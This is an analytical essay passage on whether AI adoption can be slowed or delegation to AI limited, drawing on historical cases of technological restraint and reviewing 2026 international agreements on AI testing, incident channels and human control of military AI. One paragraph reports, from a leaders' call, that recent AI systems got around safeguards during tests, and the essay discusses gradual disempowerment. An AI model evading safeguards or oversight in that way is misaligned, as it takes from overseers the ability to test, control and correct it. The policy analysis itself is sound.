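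Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, drew the opposite lesson in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022). She listed many technologies that people had slowed or abandoned despite their apparent value, including nuclear power, human cloning, genetically modified food and geoengineering. From the 1970s to the 2000s, for example, American regulators prevented human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. Her list shows that restraint is common, but whether it could work for AI depends on why it worked in each case.

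The economic stakes were larger with nuclear power. American utilities stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s and ordered hardly any for the next three decades. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 hardened public opposition, but orders had already fallen because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. The halt was therefore only partly a decision to decline the technology. France meanwhile built enough reactors to supply around 70% of its electricity, and Germany closed its last ones in 2023.

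Barnett and colleagues answer that nuclear power was easy to give up because coal, oil, gas and dams do the same job at a similar price. They are largely right. France didn't become more powerful than the United States by building reactors, so Americans had little to fear from holding back. Rival states never agreed to restrict nuclear power, so the case shows only that fear and regulation can restrict a useful technology in a rich country for a generation.

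Human cloning comes closer to a worldwide refusal. Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, and many countries then banned the cloning of people. In 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against it, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. There is still no confirmed case of a cloned person. Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018, which suggests that the remaining obstacles aren't only technical.

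Barnett and colleagues accept the refusal to clone people as an apparent counterexample, but point out that cloning would take decades to bring any benefit. A government that cloned a brilliant physicist today would wait 25 years and then have one more adult, who might not want to do physics. An AI system can earn money within months, and its owner can copy it at once. The refusal to clone people has lasted without inspectors because hardly anyone had a strong reason to break it, so it is weak evidence of how states would act under pressure.

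Neither technology offered gains as large as those from AI that could do most human work. Barnett and colleagues consider nuclear weapons the proper test, because nothing else could replace them, and many countries did build them. But restraint has been more common than they imply. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and more than sixty years later only nine have it. Dozens of others could have built it but didn't, because of inspections, allies' protection and the threat of penalties. The strongest states kept theirs, however, and the equivalent for AI would be restraint by every country except the United States and China.

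### Delay, and close substitutes for delegation

Barnett and colleagues argue that people can't forgo a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages, but concede that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible." Delay and regulation are most of what people worried about a gradual takeover are asking for, so even if Barnett and colleagues are right, their conclusion weakens the case for slowing down less than it first appears to. They oppose delay because automation could bring cures and abundance sooner. That argument is about whether delay is worthwhile, and they wouldn't need it if delay were impossible.

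In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay, Drago rejects total determinism and argues that people can influence which technologies come first. For example, better ways to audit AI systems could arrive before governments hand their ministries over to AI, or long afterwards. The order could matter a great deal even if both were inevitable.

Barnett and colleagues' point about substitutes also supports limiting delegation. If a technology is easy to restrict when something else works nearly as well, then how easily states can keep AI from making a given decision alone depends on how well a human advised by AI would do instead. The insurer in the previous section kept 89% of its possible savings while people decided all its large claims. A state that accepted a similar limit would fall behind much more slowly than one that refused to use AI.

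They would reply that human involvement becomes a bottleneck. In their example, a person with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms. This is persuasive where people do much of the work, but less so where they only decide a few important cases. If the insurer grew to ten times its size, it would still sacrifice the same 11%, as long as it could find enough adjusters. Where seconds matter, as in shooting down a missile, a rival that removed its human operators could gain a real advantage.

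### What governments agreed in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, governments produced several agreements and appeals, most of which concern testing or communication.

| Initiative | Participants | Main content | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington summit, September | US and China | Regular talks and a channel for AI incidents | Communication |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September | Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission | Mandatory tests and a possible oversight body | Safety testing |
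| Paris Call, 9 November | Governments and AI companies | Shared evaluations, shutdown mechanisms and alerts | Safety testing and communication |
| Shenzhen summit, 19 November | US and China | Human involvement in major military actions | Delegation, in the military only |
| UN Secretary-General's appeals, 23 and 24 November | Nobody has yet committed to them | A global risk framework and human control of lethal force | Safety testing, and delegation in the military |

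At the Washington summit, Presidents Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) said the two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, but reported no major breakthroughs.

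The United States and China described their deal in different words. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still called it AI. This difference hardly matters for a hotline, but it would matter a lot in a treaty that had to define what it restricted.

If the two countries are in an assurance game, talking could help by itself, because it can raise each side's confidence in the other. A channel for reporting AI incidents might also stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. But these steps don't oblige either government to slow adoption, and in a prisoner's dilemma neither would choose to.

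The Shenzhen summit produced the only reported commitment on delegation. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first statement covers every decision, while the second would let a general launch an operation and leave AI to choose thousands of targets. "Involved" could also mean as little as a signature. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

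The two governments probably reached this understanding before any other because neither president gains from an AI system that starts a war on its own, so each has reason to hold back if the other does. In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi had similarly affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding doesn't cover offices and factories, which a government may well expect to gain by automating first.

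Competition continued alongside the talks. AsiaOne also reported that on the Monday before the summit ended, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models.

In the race model, such controls could help or harm. A larger lead lets a team take more care, but the controls may also increase enmity, which reduces care. If they raised the American lead from 0.3 to 0.45 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.9, the leader's care would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. If enmity stayed the same, care would rise to 0.9. Nobody has measured the lead or the enmity, and a leader could also use its advantage to adopt faster.

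The Paris Call has more detailed terms but lacks the most important participants, as the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Developers promise to disclose known risks, support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and build mechanisms to shut down models within their control, according to the text the Dutch government published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Governments promise protected channels for whistleblowers, but the signatories set no shared limits on risk. The Dutch government lists nine states and nine companies as signatories, while Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six states and ten companies.

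The Paris text does not limit what people may delegate to AI. Its stated aim is "to lay the necessary foundations for safe adoption", and it presents independent testing partly as a way to earn the trust that wider adoption needs. Such testing may well reduce accidents and the risk from misaligned systems, but it could also speed up gradual disempowerment, because companies will hand more work to systems that have passed respected tests.

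In their September call, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission went further, asking for mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), as posted on the President of Finland's page, cites recent AI systems that got around safeguards during tests. Like the bills in Congress, the call responds to systems that visibly misbehave.

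UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries on 23 November to create a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He spoke in Barbados at a summit whose closing statement urged more investment in AI capacity in poorer countries. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every state should have the chance to build and use AI on its own terms. Governments that feel left behind are unlikely to support a general slowdown, though they might accept limits on delegation to AI that also applied to the richest states.

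The next day Guterres told the Security Council that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, and repeated his call for talks on a binding agreement about lethal autonomous weapons, as Xinhua reported in *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Such an agreement would put legal limits on delegation, but the Secretary-General can't make states negotiate one. Trump and Xi could act sooner, since they are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could start by writing down which military actions count as major and what a human has to do before one begins.
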